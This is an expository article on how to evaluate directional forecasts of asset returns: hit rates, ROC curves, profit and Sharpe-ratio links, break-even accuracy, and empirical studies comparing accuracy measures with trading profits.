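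Later studies don't settle the matter. Chevapatrakul (2013), in *Return sign forecasts based on conditional risk*, forecast the direction of the UK share index from two measures of its risk. One measure predicted better than the other, both in the original sample and on new data, and a trading rule with several probability thresholds earned more than holding the index throughout. Campisi, Muzzioli and De Baets, in *A comparison of machine learning methods for predicting the direction*, predicted the direction of the S&P 500 from volatility indices between 2011 and 2022. The machine-learning models beat a linear regression, and random forests and a related method called bagging did best. This doesn't show that they would beat a constant forecast, because US shares mostly rose over that period.

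So the mathematical link between volatility and signs is secure, but the evidence that investors can use it to improve their forecasts is thin.

### ROC curves

A probability score evaluates forecasts without a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how they perform at every threshold. It comes from signal-detection research of the 1950s, and Jordà and Taylor (2011) adapted it to trading in *Performance Evaluation of Zero Net-Investment Strategies*.

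A forecaster calls "up" whenever the forecast is above a threshold $c$. With a very low threshold, the forecaster catches every rise and no falls. Raising it catches more falls but misses more rises. The ROC curve plots the share of rises called correctly against the share of falls wrongly called "up". Jordà and Taylor prefer its mirror image, which plots the share of rises called correctly against the share of falls called correctly. They call it the correct classification frontier, by analogy with the frontier that shows how much of one good an economy can produce for a given amount of another.

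With an uninformative forecast, the two shares add up to one at every threshold, and the frontier is a straight diagonal line. The greatest height of the frontier above that line is the highest timing score available at any threshold, which statisticians know as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. In the example, it is 0.104, at the 60% threshold. (Anyone who picks the best threshold after seeing the outcomes will find a positive score even by luck, so the statistic needs its own critical values.)

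The area under the curve summarises a forecast's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen rise had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen fall, with ties counting as half. An uninformative forecast has an area of 0.5 and a perfect one has an area of 1. Over 200 months with 120 rises, the standard error of the area for a forecast without skill is about 0.04. The informed forecaster's 0.552 would therefore be hard to tell from luck after nearly 17 years.

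Jordà and Taylor argue that the Brier, logarithmic and Kuipers scores are appropriate only if the loss each one implies matches the investor's own. The curve does not assume a particular loss. An investor who minds missed rises and missed falls equally should call "up" whenever the probability exceeds 50%, which it always does in the example. If a missed fall is 1.5 times as bad as a missed rise, the right threshold is 60%, and knowing which months will be turbulent changes the investor's calls.

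The curve depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the informed forecaster said 99% in calm months and 1% in turbulent ones, the area under the curve would still be 0.552, but the Brier and logarithmic scores would be very poor. A user who needs to know how likely a rise is, and not just which months are more likely to have one, also needs a probability score.

### When returns are predictable but signs are not

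Average returns can also be predictable when signs are not. Portnaya (2026), in *The Bounce Has No Direction*, studied SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, over 8,403 trading days between 1993 and June 2026. The correlation between one day's return and the next was −0.081, so returns were on average a little lower after a rise and a little higher after a fall. The z-statistic was −7.39. A related statistic that allows for changing volatility was −3.47, which is still strong evidence of a negative correlation.

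Portnaya then kept only the signs and counted how often two consecutive days went in the same direction. The z-statistic was −1.59 (p = 0.11). Portnaya concludes that size is predictable from one day to the next but direction is not, and that a large move tends to precede a smaller one.

But a change in size alone can't produce a negative correlation between returns. If tomorrow's direction were a coin toss whatever happened today, the product of the two returns would average zero, however their sizes were related. Both results can hold if reversals are concentrated among large moves. Suppose a rise of 0.5% is followed by another rise of 0.5%, and on another occasion a rise of 3% is followed by a fall of 3%. The signs agree half the time, as with a coin toss, but the products of the returns are 0.25 and −9, so the large reversal makes the correlation negative.

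The sign test shares the binomial test's flaw of using 50% as its benchmark. If 54% of days were rises, independent signs would agree 50.3% of the time. Portnaya's z-statistic implies that they agreed on about 49.1% of days (the text gives 49.6%, which doesn't match the statistic). Compared with 50.3%, that would be a significant reversal in direction, with a p-value of about 3%.

Even so, the reversal is much weaker in signs than in returns. If returns were normally distributed with a correlation of −0.081, returns on consecutive days would have the same sign only 47.4% of the time, so a forecaster who used the correlation to predict returns would have a less impressive hit rate than its size suggests.

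### Separate models for sign and size

Because the sign and size of a return can depend on different variables, some researchers model them separately and combine the results. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* gives an artificial example in which one variable determines a return's sign and another determines its size. Together they predict the return perfectly, but a linear regression on them leaves 59.5% of the return's variance unexplained and gives no weight to the variable that determines size.

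Monthly returns on the S&P 500 above the riskless rate show this pattern faintly. The previous month's short-term interest rate had a correlation of −0.143 with the sign of the return and −0.097 with the return itself. The gap between the yields of riskier and safer corporate bonds was more closely related to the size of the move.

The model first estimates a probability distribution for the size of next month's move, $M$, from predictors such as these. It then makes the chance of a rise depend both on the predictors and on the size of the move in the same month:

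$$P(\text{rise} \mid M, x) = \Phi(a + b'x + \beta M)$$

Here $x$ stands for the predictors, and $\beta$ measures how the chance of a rise changes with the size of the move. Nobody knows next month's size in advance, so the forecast averages over all possible sizes, weighted by their probabilities. With $S$ equal to one for a rise and zero for a fall, the expected return is

$$E(R) = 2E(MS) - E(M)$$

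This forecast, unlike the one in Christoffersen and Diebold's theory, can be negative because the predictors can lower the chance of a rise below one half.

The researchers chose the predictors by the area under the ROC curve, which led to better forecasts on new data than choosing them by squared error. They forecast the 487 months up to December 2021. With up to five predictors, the model had a lower squared error than the historical average return, whereas a linear regression never did. With three predictors, a strategy of switching between shares and the riskless asset turned $1 into $181.68 after trading costs, compared with $104.63 from holding shares throughout, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points a year.

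The strategy did best with three predictors and worse with four to six, so an investor who had to choose the number in 1981 might have done less well. The forecasts were also statistically indistinguishable from those of older models that connect sign and size through a copula, a function that joins two distributions into one. That suggests that sign and size are only weakly related in monthly returns, and that most of the improvement came from modeling them separately.

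## How much money is a hit rate worth?

The simplest way to trade on a directional forecast is to buy the asset when the forecast is "up" and sell it short when the forecast is "down". A short seller borrows the asset, sells it, and hopes to buy it back at a lower price. If the trader stakes the same amount each time, they gain the size of the move when the forecast is correct and lose it when the forecast is wrong.

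### The profit formula

Let $r$ be the return in a period, and let $h$ equal one if the call was right and zero if it was wrong. The trader's profit is $|r|(2h-1)$. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the expected profit is

$$E(\text{profit}) = E|r|\,(2H-1) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, |r|)$$

The first term is what a forecaster with a hit rate of $H$ would earn if they were equally accurate on large and small moves. The second term corrects for any difference in accuracy between the two. The covariance is $H(1-H)(W-L)$, where $W$ is the average size of the move on correct calls and $L$ is the average size on wrong ones.

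The second term can easily be larger than the first. The table gives two invented cases and then the running example, using the earlier assumption that moves averaged 0.8% on correct calls and 1.0% on wrong ones.

| Hit rate | Average win | Average loss | First term | Second term | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 | +1.52 | −1.62 | −0.10 |
| 40% | 3 | 1 | −0.36 | +0.96 | +0.60 |
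| 53% (running example) | 0.8% | 1.0% | +0.054% | −0.100% | −0.046% |

Traders who sell insurance against market crashes have records like the first row. They collect a small premium most of the time and occasionally pay out a large sum. Trend followers often have records like the second, with many small losses and a few large gains.

### Break-even hit rates

The trader breaks even when the wins pay for the losses, $HW = (1-H)L$. Trading costs of $c$ per period raise the required hit rate:

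$$H^* = \frac{L + c}{W + L}$$

Without costs, the forecaster in the running example would need a hit rate of 1.0/1.8, or 55.6%, to break even. A cost of 0.05% per period would raise that to 58.3%.

If wins and losses have the same average size $a$, the formula becomes $1/2 + c/(2a)$. The break-even rate is 50% without costs, and costs raise it less when moves are larger. Random moves grow with the square root of the holding period, but the cost of opening a position doesn't depend on how long the trader holds it. The table assumes a trading day of six and a half hours and normally distributed returns with a daily volatility of 1%, for which the average absolute move is about 0.8 times the volatility.

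| Holding period | Average move | Break-even, cost 0.01% | Break-even, cost 0.05% | Break-even, cost 0.10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.31% | 51.6% | 58.0% | 66.0% |
| 1 day | 0.80% | 50.6% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| 5 days | 1.78% | 50.3% | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| 20 days | 3.57% | 50.1% | 50.7% | 51.4% |

A forecaster with a 53% hit rate could therefore make money at a one-week horizon and lose it at a one-hour horizon. Frömmel and Lampaert (2015), in *Does frequency matter for intraday technical trading?*, tested two rules that trade Russian rubles against US dollars based on patterns in past prices. Profits were much more common when the rules traded more often, but trading costs removed most of them at every frequency.

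Interest can also make a wrong call profitable or a correct one unprofitable. *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* (2015) argues that predicting the direction correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable currency trade. For example, a trader who borrows in one currency at 1% a year and lends in another at 5% earns about 0.33% a month in net interest. If the second currency falls by 0.2% against the first in a month, the trader still makes money despite being wrong about the direction.

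### From forecast correlation to hit rate

To go further, we need an assumption about how accuracy varies with the size of the move. The usual one is that forecasts and returns are jointly normal with means of zero. The hit rate then depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between forecasts and returns.

Scale both variables to a standard deviation of one. Let $u$ and $v$ be independent standard normal variables, with $u$ as the return and $\rho u + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,v$ as the forecast. Each pair $(u, v)$ is a point on a plane, and its direction from the origin is equally likely to be any angle. The return is positive on one half of the plane. The forecast is also positive on one half, but the boundary of that half is rotated by an angle of $\arccos\rho$. The signs differ only in the two wedges between the boundaries, each $\arccos\rho$ wide, out of a full circle of $2\pi$. The chance of a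 wrong call is therefore $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, and

$$H = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

*Introducing the CZAR Loss* (Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to study how to train models that predict returns. A hit rate of 51% corresponds to a forecast correlation of 0.031, 53% to 0.094 and 55% to 0.156. With no correlation the hit rate is 50%, because the formula assumes that returns have no drift. That assumption would be wrong for monthly share returns, where a constant forecast of "up" is right well over half the time.

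### Three Sharpe ratios for one hit rate

Suppose a forecaster predicts the direction of a daily return with 51% accuracy. The returns are normal with a mean of zero and a volatility of 1%, and there are 252 trading days in a year. The Sharpe ratio still depends on how the hits relate to the size of the moves and on how much the trader stakes.

If accuracy is the same for large and small moves, only the first term of the profit formula remains. The average gain is 0.80% × 0.02, or about 0.016% a day. The standard deviation of the daily profit is almost exactly 1%, so the daily Sharpe ratio is 0.016. Multiplying by the square root of 252 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.25.

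Under the jointly normal model, the forecaster is right more often on large moves. The chance of a correct call on a move of $m$ standard deviations is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho\, m}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

At a correlation of 0.031, the hit rate is close to 50% for very small moves, 51.3% for a move of one standard deviation, 52.5% for two and 53.8% for three. The average gain rises to $\rho \times 0.80\%$, or 0.025% a day, and the annual Sharpe ratio rises to 0.40.

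The trader can do better by staking more when the forecast is larger. If the position is proportional to the forecast, the daily Sharpe ratio is $\rho/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$, which is almost equal to the forecast correlation $\rho$. The annual ratio is 0.50, twice that of the first case, with the same 51% hit rate.

| | Average gain per day | Annual Sharpe ratio | Cost per dollar traded that erases the gain | Years until the profit is significant |
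|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits unrelated to size | 0.016% | 0.25 | 0.016% | 60 |
| Jointly normal, equal stakes | 0.025% | 0.40 | 0.025% | 24 |
| Jointly normal, stakes scaled to the forecast | 0.031% | 0.50 | 0.028% | 15 |

The costs in the fourth column apply when each day's forecast is unrelated to the previous one. With equal stakes, the position then reverses on half of all days, and each reversal means trading two dollars for every dollar staked, so trading averages one dollar a day per dollar staked. On a stake of $1 million, the first forecaster gains about $160 a day and must trade an average of $1 million a day. If the forecast changed direction only one day in ten, the trader could afford costs five times as high.

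The last column shows how long the record must be, on average, for the profit to be 1.96 standard errors above zero. The hit rate would take 38 years to reach the same level of significance. In the jointly normal model, profits are better evidence of skill than the hit rate because the forecaster is right more often on days with large moves. When hits are unrelated to the size of the move, the sizes add only noise, so profits take longer than the hit rate to become significant.

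Daily returns have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which makes the average move smaller relative to the volatility. Pfeffer and colleagues treat a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom as typical of daily share returns. With that distribution, the first Sharpe ratio would be about 0.23.

### Losing to a forecast of zero

A forecaster with a profitable hit rate can have larger errors than one who always predicts no change. Pfeffer and colleagues model a forecast as a fraction of the true return plus random noise. If the fraction is 0.1 and the noise has half the volatility of the returns, the formula above gives a hit rate of 56.3%. In their simulation, this forecast had a mean squared error of 1.079, compared with 1.007 for always predicting zero. At this level of noise, the forecaster would need a hit rate of 58.3% to match the zero forecast. They prove that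 the threshold is the same for squared error, absolute error and any other loss that depends only on the size of the error and increases with it.

The threshold depends on the size of the forecasts, so the forecaster could avoid it by making them smaller. Zhao and colleagues show that predictions have a lower squared error than a forecast of zero exactly when their position size is less than twice their directional alignment. Position size is the typical size of the predictions relative to that of the outcomes, and directional alignment is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, calculated without subtracting their means. In the example, the position size is 0.51 and twice the alignment is 0.39, so the forecaster fails. Halving every forecast would reduce the position size to 0.25, and the forecaster would pass with the same hit rate and the same trades.

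A model trained to minimise squared error learns to make this reduction itself, and its predictions may shrink so close to zero that they carry little directional information. Pfeffer and colleagues therefore propose a loss that penalises predictions only lightly when they are too large but in the right direction. Models trained with it on 15-minute and hourly bitcoin returns had better directional accuracy on large moves and higher Sharpe ratios before costs. However, their predictions are deliberately biased, so a user can't read them as expected returns.

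### Timing skill as free put options

In *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. I* (1981), Merton priced directional skill by comparing it with a put option, which pays its holder when an asset falls below a fixed price.

Suppose an investor holds shares when a forecaster predicts that they will beat Treasury bills, and bills otherwise. Let $Z$ be the return on shares and $R$ the riskless return. With a perfect forecaster, the investor always gets the higher of the two:

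$$\max(Z, R) = Z + \max(R - Z,\, 0)$$

The last term is the payoff of a put option on the shares. The investor gets the return on shares plus a free put, so the forecasts are worth the put's market price. The Black-Scholes formula gives a price of $2\Phi(\sigma/2) - 1$ per dollar invested, where $\sigma$ is the volatility over the period. At the monthly volatility of 4.42% that Fama and French measured for US shares, the price is 1.76%. Perfect monthly forecasts would be worth about $17,600 a month to an investor with $1 million.

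Real forecasters make mistakes. If $p_R$ is the share of rises called correctly and $TS$ is the timing score (zero for a forecast without information), then the investor's average return for a given market return is

$$p_R Z + (1-p_R) R + TS \times \max(R - Z,\, 0)$$

On average, the investor holds a fixed mix of shares and bills plus a fraction of a free put. That fraction is the timing score, which is 0.044 for the forecaster in the running example. If the periods were months, the put would be worth $17,600 on a $1 million portfolio, so the forecasts would be worth 0.044 × $17,600, or about $780 a month, before trading costs. This figure is an average, so it ignores the extra risk that the forecaster's mistakes add to a single portfolio.

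The valuation also rests on Henriksson and Merton's assumption that accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the move. In the running example it does, because the forecaster's wrong calls fall on larger moves. If returns are measured above the riskless rate, holding shares only after "up" calls would have earned 0.003% per period, while keeping 60% of the money in shares throughout would have earned 0.031%. The formula therefore gives a positive value to forecasts that would have reduced the investor's return. In the jointly normal model, by contrast, the formula would undervalue the 51% forecaster by about a third.

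An outsider often sees a fund's returns but not its manager's forecasts. A successful market timer holds more shares before the market does well, so the fund's return plotted against the market's should curve upwards, as it would for a fund that owned options. Henriksson and Merton report that Treynor and Mazuy (1966) looked for this curve in the annual returns of 57 mutual funds and found significant evidence of it in only one. If no manager could time the market, about three funds would be expected to show such evidence by chance.

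A manager without skill can create the same curve by buying options, but their cost lowers the fund's return elsewhere. Hübner (2015), in *Option Replication and the Performance of a Market Timer*, calculates what it would cost to give a passive portfolio a similar curve with options, and uses that cost to adjust the manager's measured performance. The result depends on which option the evaluator chooses.

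### Two states and two actions

Granger and Pesaran argue in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* that evaluating a forecast should start from the decision it is meant to inform, as it often does in weather forecasting. Their basic case has two states of the world and two possible actions.

For an investor, the states could be a fall and a rise, and the actions could be to sell or to hold. Let $B$ be the benefit of having sold before a fall, and $C$ the cost of having sold before a rise. Selling pays when the probability of a fall is greater than $C/(B+C)$. If $f$ is the share of periods with a fall, $k$ the share of falls that the forecaster catches and $a$ the share of rises that the forecaster wrongly calls "down", then following the forecasts instead of always holding is worth, per period,

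$$V = f\,k\,B - (1-f)\,a\,C$$

The timing score, $k - a$, is proportional to this value when $C/(B+C) = f$, because $fB$ then equals $(1-f)C$ and the formula reduces to $V = fB(k-a)$. Without a forecast, an investor with these costs and benefits would be indifferent between selling and holding, so any information is useful.

The timing score can mislead other investors. The table applies the running example to three investors who each gain $100 by selling before a fall but lose different amounts by selling before a rise.

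| Cost of selling before a rise | Always hold | Always sell | Follow the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0 | $19.00 | $9.25 |
| $85.19 | $0 | $0 | $2.04 |
| $100 | $0 | −$8.00 | −$1.00 |

The first investor should always sell and the third should always hold, so only the second gains from the forecasts. For the third investor, the two kinds of mistake cost the same, so the excess hit rate is the right measure. Its value of minus one percentage point corresponds to the loss of $1.

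A fall followed 44.2% of the "up" calls and 48.75% of the "down" calls. The forecasts are therefore useful only to investors whose threshold for selling is a probability of a fall between those two figures. Any other investor would make the same decision whatever the forecaster said.

Trading costs narrow the range further. A fee of about $5 per sale, which is small compared with the $100 at stake, would make the forecasts worthless to the second investor.

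The payoffs here are fixed amounts, but an investor's gain from selling before a fall depends on how far the market falls. The table therefore also relies on Merton's assumption, unless the averages of $B$ and $C$ come from the moves that the forecaster called right or wrong.

### Measures that include the size of the move

With $H_w$ for the size-weighted hit rate, the share of the total movement that the forecaster called correctly, the profit formula becomes

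$$E(\text{profit}) = E|r|\,(2H_w - 1)$$

Without trading costs, a trader with equal stakes makes money exactly when $H_w$ is above 50%. In the running example, $H_w$ is 47.4%, so the trader lost money despite a 53% hit rate. In the jointly normal model, $H_w$ is $(1+\rho)/2$, or 51.6% for the forecaster with a 51% hit rate.

Zhao and colleagues used size-weighted hit rates to judge language models' forecasts of US economic releases between December 2025 and May 2026. They converted each forecast into a predicted move in S&P 500 futures, from five minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it, then compared its sign with that of the actual move. GPT-5 scored 57.2%, Qwen3-80B 56.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 43.0% and Qwen3-235B 38.8%. Trading the same amount on each of GPT-5's forecasts would have gained 14.4% of the average move per release, before costs.

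That gain could easily be luck. Sixteen indicators over about five months give at most about 80 releases, so even an unweighted hit rate would have a standard error of more than five points. Weighting makes the error larger because a few big moves count for most of the total. The paper's error bars reflect uncertainty about how strongly the market reacts to each indicator, not the small number of releases.

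A size-weighted hit rate still needs a benchmark other than 50% when the asset has a drift. In the running example, always forecasting "up" would have scored 52.9%. Weighting by size also makes the hit rate more sensitive to extreme outcomes. If one day in a record of 1,000 days with 0.8% moves were instead a 20% crash, that day would count for 2.4 percentage points of the weighted hit rate, compared with 0.1 points of the plain hit rate.

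Blaskowitz and Herwartz use a more general loss function, proposed by Granger, Pesaran and Skouras, that lets the researcher decide what a correct or wrong call is worth, depending on the direction and size of the actual move. In a simple version, a correct call scores the size of the move and a wrong call scores zero. The average score is in the units of the variable, such as dollars or percentage points, so it is closer to profit than a hit rate is, but comparing scores between a calm currency and a volatile share means little. The score doesn't depend on the size of the forecast, which keeps outlying forecasts from dominating it but leaves out information that a trader who scales stakes to the forecast would want.

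Neither measure includes a test against luck. For that, a researcher can use the profit test that Anatolyev and Gerko proposed in *A trading approach to testing for predictability* (2005). With $s_t$ equal to +1 for an "up" call and −1 for a "down" call, the excess profit over random trades with the same mix of calls is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} s_t r_t - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} s_t\right)\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} r_t\right)$$

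The second part removes the profit that comes from calling "up" more often than "down" in a rising market. Dividing the excess profit by its standard error gives a statistic equal to $\sqrt{n}$ times the correlation between calls and returns. The Pesaran-Timmermann test differs only in using the signs of returns and ignoring their size.

Testing profit instead of direction can reverse the verdict on a set of forecasts. In the running example, the trader's average profit was −0.046% and the average return was 0.052%. "Up" calls outnumbered "down" calls by 20% of the periods, so the excess profit is −0.046% − 0.2 × 0.052%, or −0.056%. If the market moved exactly 0.8% on every correct call and exactly 1.0% on every wrong one, the profit statistic would be −2.03, compared with a Pesaran-Timmermann statistic of +1.42. The same forecasts would be weakly informative about direction but significantly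 harmful to anyone who traded on them.

The profit test assumes that calls and returns are independent if the forecaster has no skill. *A Simple Out-of-Sample Test of Predictability against the Random Walk Benchmark* argues that economic data are usually dependent, and that the part the test subtracts can be sizable in practice even when it should be zero. The paper's alternative test drops that part and tests the average profit directly. This suits exchange rates, which may have no drift, but in a rising share market a forecaster who always said "up" would eventually pass. *Categorical Forecasts and Non-Categorical Loss Functions* (2020) proposes a test based on tables of counts for users who care about the return as well as its direction.

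Like the directional tests, the profit test is undefined for a forecaster who always predicts the same direction. It also ignores trading costs and the trader's risk. A forecaster who was right about one crash could have a large excess profit, but an investor would still have to decide whether one crash is enough evidence of skill.

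## What do studies find when they compare hit rates with profits?

To test whether more accurate forecasts earn more money, a researcher can take a group of forecasts, calculate what a trader would have earned from each, and check which measure of accuracy is most closely related to the profits. Most early studies compared the hit rate with squared error.

### Interest-rate forecasts

In *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, Leitch and Tanner (1991) asked why firms pay for professional forecasts when a naive model does about as well by the usual error measures. They suspected that those measures have little to do with what a forecast is worth, so they looked at the profits from trading on forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills. One of their trading rules followed the direction of the forecast. The trader bought bills if the rate was forecast to fall, because a bill's price rises when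 its rate falls, and sold short otherwise.

A study summarised by Dorfman and McIntosh (1997) in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts* found only very weak relationships between error measures and profit. The correlation between profit and root mean squared error was not significant, and it often had the wrong sign, meaning that forecasts with larger errors earned more. Directional accuracy was significantly correlated with profit, so the result favours the hit rate.

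The wrong sign can come about because a forecast with large errors may still get the direction right, as in the teaching case from The Economics Network. Part of the finding is also built into the trading rule. If the trader acts only on the direction of the forecast, its size can't affect the profit. The hit rate, on the other hand, will be correlated with profit even if nobody has any skill. Suppose many forecasters toss coins to predict the same moves $r_t$, and each stakes the same amount every time. The lucky ones have high hit rates and also tend to make money. Across these forecasters, the correlation between hit rate and profit is

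$$\frac{\text{mean of } |r_t|}{\sqrt{\text{mean of } r_t^2}}$$

This is 0.80 for normally distributed moves and 0.74 for the Student-t distribution used earlier to model daily share returns. A strong correlation between hit rate and profit therefore shows only that the hit rate is a reasonable way to rank the forecasters when the stakes are equal. It is not evidence that any of them has skill, or that the average one made money.

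### GNP, farm prices and currencies

Leitch and Tanner (1995), in *Professional economic forecasts*, studied the same puzzle for gross national product (GNP). Twenty years of evaluations had concluded that professional forecasts were little better than predicting no change or using a simple statistical model of the series' past. The professional forecasts clearly beat these cheaper alternatives on directional accuracy. Leitch and Tanner also found no systematic relationship between directional accuracy and the error measures in the earlier studies.

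This evidence is weaker than the interest-rate study. Nobody trades GNP directly, so Leitch and Tanner assumed that the link between direction and profit carries over from interest rates. A forecast of no change is also easy to beat on directional accuracy, because it predicts no direction.

Dorfman and McIntosh instead asked how much a trader with a given hit rate would earn. They combined actual daily prices of corn and soybean futures (contracts to buy or sell a crop at a set price on a later date) with artificial forecasts that were right with a chosen probability. The trader held one contract of 5,000 bushels, long or short according to the forecast, and paid $50 for each complete purchase and sale. They simulated 5,000 years of 250 trading days for each hit rate. The table gives the results on 1988 prices for a trader who is almost indifferent to risk. These results are within $100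 of the average profit.

| Hit rate | Corn | Soybeans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$6,181 | −$6,280 |
| 55% | −$1,699 | $6,421 |
| 60% | $2,503 | $18,775 |
| 70% | $11,061 | $44,474 |
| 100% | $36,975 | $120,361 |

A forecaster who is guessing will change position on about half of the 250 days. This costs about $6,250 a year, which accounts for almost the whole loss in the first row. The cost per trade is the same for both crops, but an average day's move was worth about $170 on a corn contract and $500 on a soybean contract. A forecaster therefore had to be right about 57% of the time to break even on corn, but only about 52.5% of the time on soybeans. A 55% hit rate would have lost money on corn and made money on soybeans.

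Profits also varied a lot at a given level of skill. The published figures imply that a 55% forecaster of soybean prices earned about $6,500 a year on average, with a standard deviation of about $11,500, so roughly three years in ten would have ended in a loss. Some of that variation comes from the yearly hit rate, which fluctuates around 55%, and some from whether the hits fall on days with large moves. The simulation spreads the hits at random over the year, so it can't show whether real forecasters tend to be right about the large moves.

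Dorfman and McIntosh also propose a measure of what a trader would pay for such forecasts, but its estimates are implausible. For a moderately cautious trader, it values 60% accuracy in soybeans at $39,235, more than twice the average profit from those forecasts.

They then tested real hog price forecasts from an econometric model, a time-series model and a university's experts. Each quarter from 1977 to 1992, the trader followed whichever source had the best record over the previous four quarters. Choosing the source with the lowest squared error earned an average of $341 a quarter, and choosing the one with the highest past profit earned $669. Choosing by past profit with a deduction for risk earned the most, up to $911, but that figure is the highest from eight assumptions about how cautious the trader was.

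The difference between the average profits of $341 and $669 could be due to chance. The quarterly profits had a standard deviation of $2,000 to $2,200, so over 64 quarters each average has a standard error of about $260. The difference would be statistically significant only if the two sets of profits had a correlation of at least 0.8. None of the selection rules used the hit rate, so the test is evidence against selecting by squared error, but it doesn't show that the hit rate would have done better.

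The economists Imad Moosa and John Vaz compared three exchange-rate models in *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading*. One explains exchange rates by countries' money supplies and incomes, another by their price levels, and the third uses only the exchange rate's own past. They estimated all three for 45 currency pairs and simulated trading on the forecasts. Profitability was more strongly correlated with directional accuracy than with the size of the forecast errors. The evidence is probably weaker than 45 separate pairs would suggest. Ten currencies make exactly 45 pairs, and if the study formed its pairs that way, a rise or fall in one currency, such as the yen, would affect nine of them.

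### Why squared error can prefer a forecast of zero

The simulation by Pfeffer and colleagues in the previous section shows how squared error and sign skill can conflict. A forecast that got the direction right about 56% of the time had a larger squared error than a constant forecast of zero. Its mean absolute error was also larger, at 0.826 compared with 0.795. The zero forecast had a hit rate of 0%, because Pfeffer and colleagues count a prediction of exactly zero as a miss.

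With the variance of returns set to one, the expected squared error of a forecast with signal $a$ and noise $s$ is

$$(1-a)^2 + s^2$$

With the simulation's signal of 0.1 and noise of 0.5, the forecast's expected squared error is 0.81 + 0.25, or 1.06, compared with 1 for the zero forecast. The signal reduces the error by 0.19, but the noise adds 0.25. The forecast's direction is informative, but its size is mostly noise, and all of that noise adds to the squared error.

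Pfeffer and colleagues' formula for the hit rate at which a forecast matches zero simplifies to $1/2 + \arcsin(s)/2\pi$, which rises quickly with the noise:

| Noise, as a share of the volatility of returns | Hit rate needed to match a forecast of zero |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51.6% |
| 25% | 54.0% |
| 50% | 58.3% |
| 75% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 75.0% |

If the noise is greater than the volatility of returns, no hit rate is high enough.

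However, shrinking the forecasts removes the problem, as the previous section explained. A regression on past forecasts and outcomes gives an estimate of the best multiplier. In this example the multiplier is 0.38, which lowers the expected squared error to 0.96. In this model, a forecast with any directional skill can have a lower squared error than a forecast of zero once it is properly scaled. The conflict matters most when people compare published forecasts without rescaling them, as in the studies of professional forecasters.

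The example makes squared error look bad, and Pfeffer and colleagues are promoting an alternative, their own loss function CZAR. CZAR multiplies the penalty for overshooting in the right direction by $1/(1+\beta|z|)$, where $z$ is the actual move in standard deviations and $\beta$ is a setting, so the discount grows with the size of the move. If $\beta$ is one, the penalty for overshooting a move of two standard deviations is a third of its usual size. They rejected a simpler, constant discount, partly because it can let a forecaster who is wrong more often than right rank above a forecast of zero. This can happen if the researcher averages the logarithms of the losses, a common way to limit the influence of extreme errors.

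### Sixteen neural networks on futures

Some newer studies train models to trade instead of to minimise forecast error. *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 designs on daily prices of 65 futures contracts in bonds, currencies, share indices, energy and other commodities. Each model output a position for every contract, from fully short to fully long, and was trained to maximise the Sharpe ratio. The designs included simple linear models such as AR1x, recurrent networks that carry information from day to day (those with "LSTM" in their names), and transformers, which weigh many past days at once. The test period ran from 2010 to 2024, and the Sharpe ratios are before trading costs.

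| Model | Hit rate | Rank by hit rate | Sharpe ratio | Rank by Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSTM | 58.8% | 1 | 2.40 | 1 |
| TFT | 58.4% | 2 | 2.27 | 3 |
| VxLSTM | 57.4% | 3 | 1.69 | 6 |
| LPatchTST | 57.2% | 4 | 2.29 | 2 |
| xLSTM | 56.8% | 5 | 1.79 | 4 |
| PsLSTM | 56.0% | 6 | 1.78 | 5 |
| VSN+Mamba2 | 55.5% | 7 | 1.10 | 8 |
| LSTM | 55.4% | 8 | 1.48 | 7 |
| Mamba2 | 54.6% | 9 | 0.80 | 9 |
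| NLinear | 54.3% | 10 | 0.52 | 14 |
| DLinear | 53.9% | 11 | 0.64 | 12 |
| ARnx | 53.8% | 12= | 0.63 | 13 |
| PatchTST | 53.8% | 12= | 0.75 | 11 |
| AR1x | 53.7% | 14 | 0.77 | 10 |
| iTransformer | 52.9% | 15 | 0.38 | 15 |
| Mamba | 52.3% | 16 | 0.36 | 16 |

The rankings by hit rate and by Sharpe ratio mostly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the correlation is about zero among the six models with hit rates between 53.7% and 54.6%. VxLSTM, for example, had a slightly higher hit rate than LPatchTST but a much lower Sharpe ratio. Over roughly 3,800 trading days, a hit rate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the differences in hit rate among those six models could easily be luck. The same is true of most of the differences in their Sharpe ratios, since each ratio has a standard error of about 0.26.

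The close agreement overall may not mean much, because the two measures probably come from the same numbers. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues define the hit rate as the fraction of periods in which the strategy correctly predicts the sign of returns, which could refer to single contracts or to the whole portfolio. A hit rate of 58.8% on single contracts would give each one a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2, even if the hits were unrelated to the size of the moves. With 65 contracts that don't all move together, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio would then be far higher than VLSTM's 2.40. The figures make more sense as the share of days on which the portfolio made money. A portfolio with normally distributed profits and a Sharpe ratio of 2.40 would gain on 56% of days, and a somewhat higher share is plausible if small gains are common.

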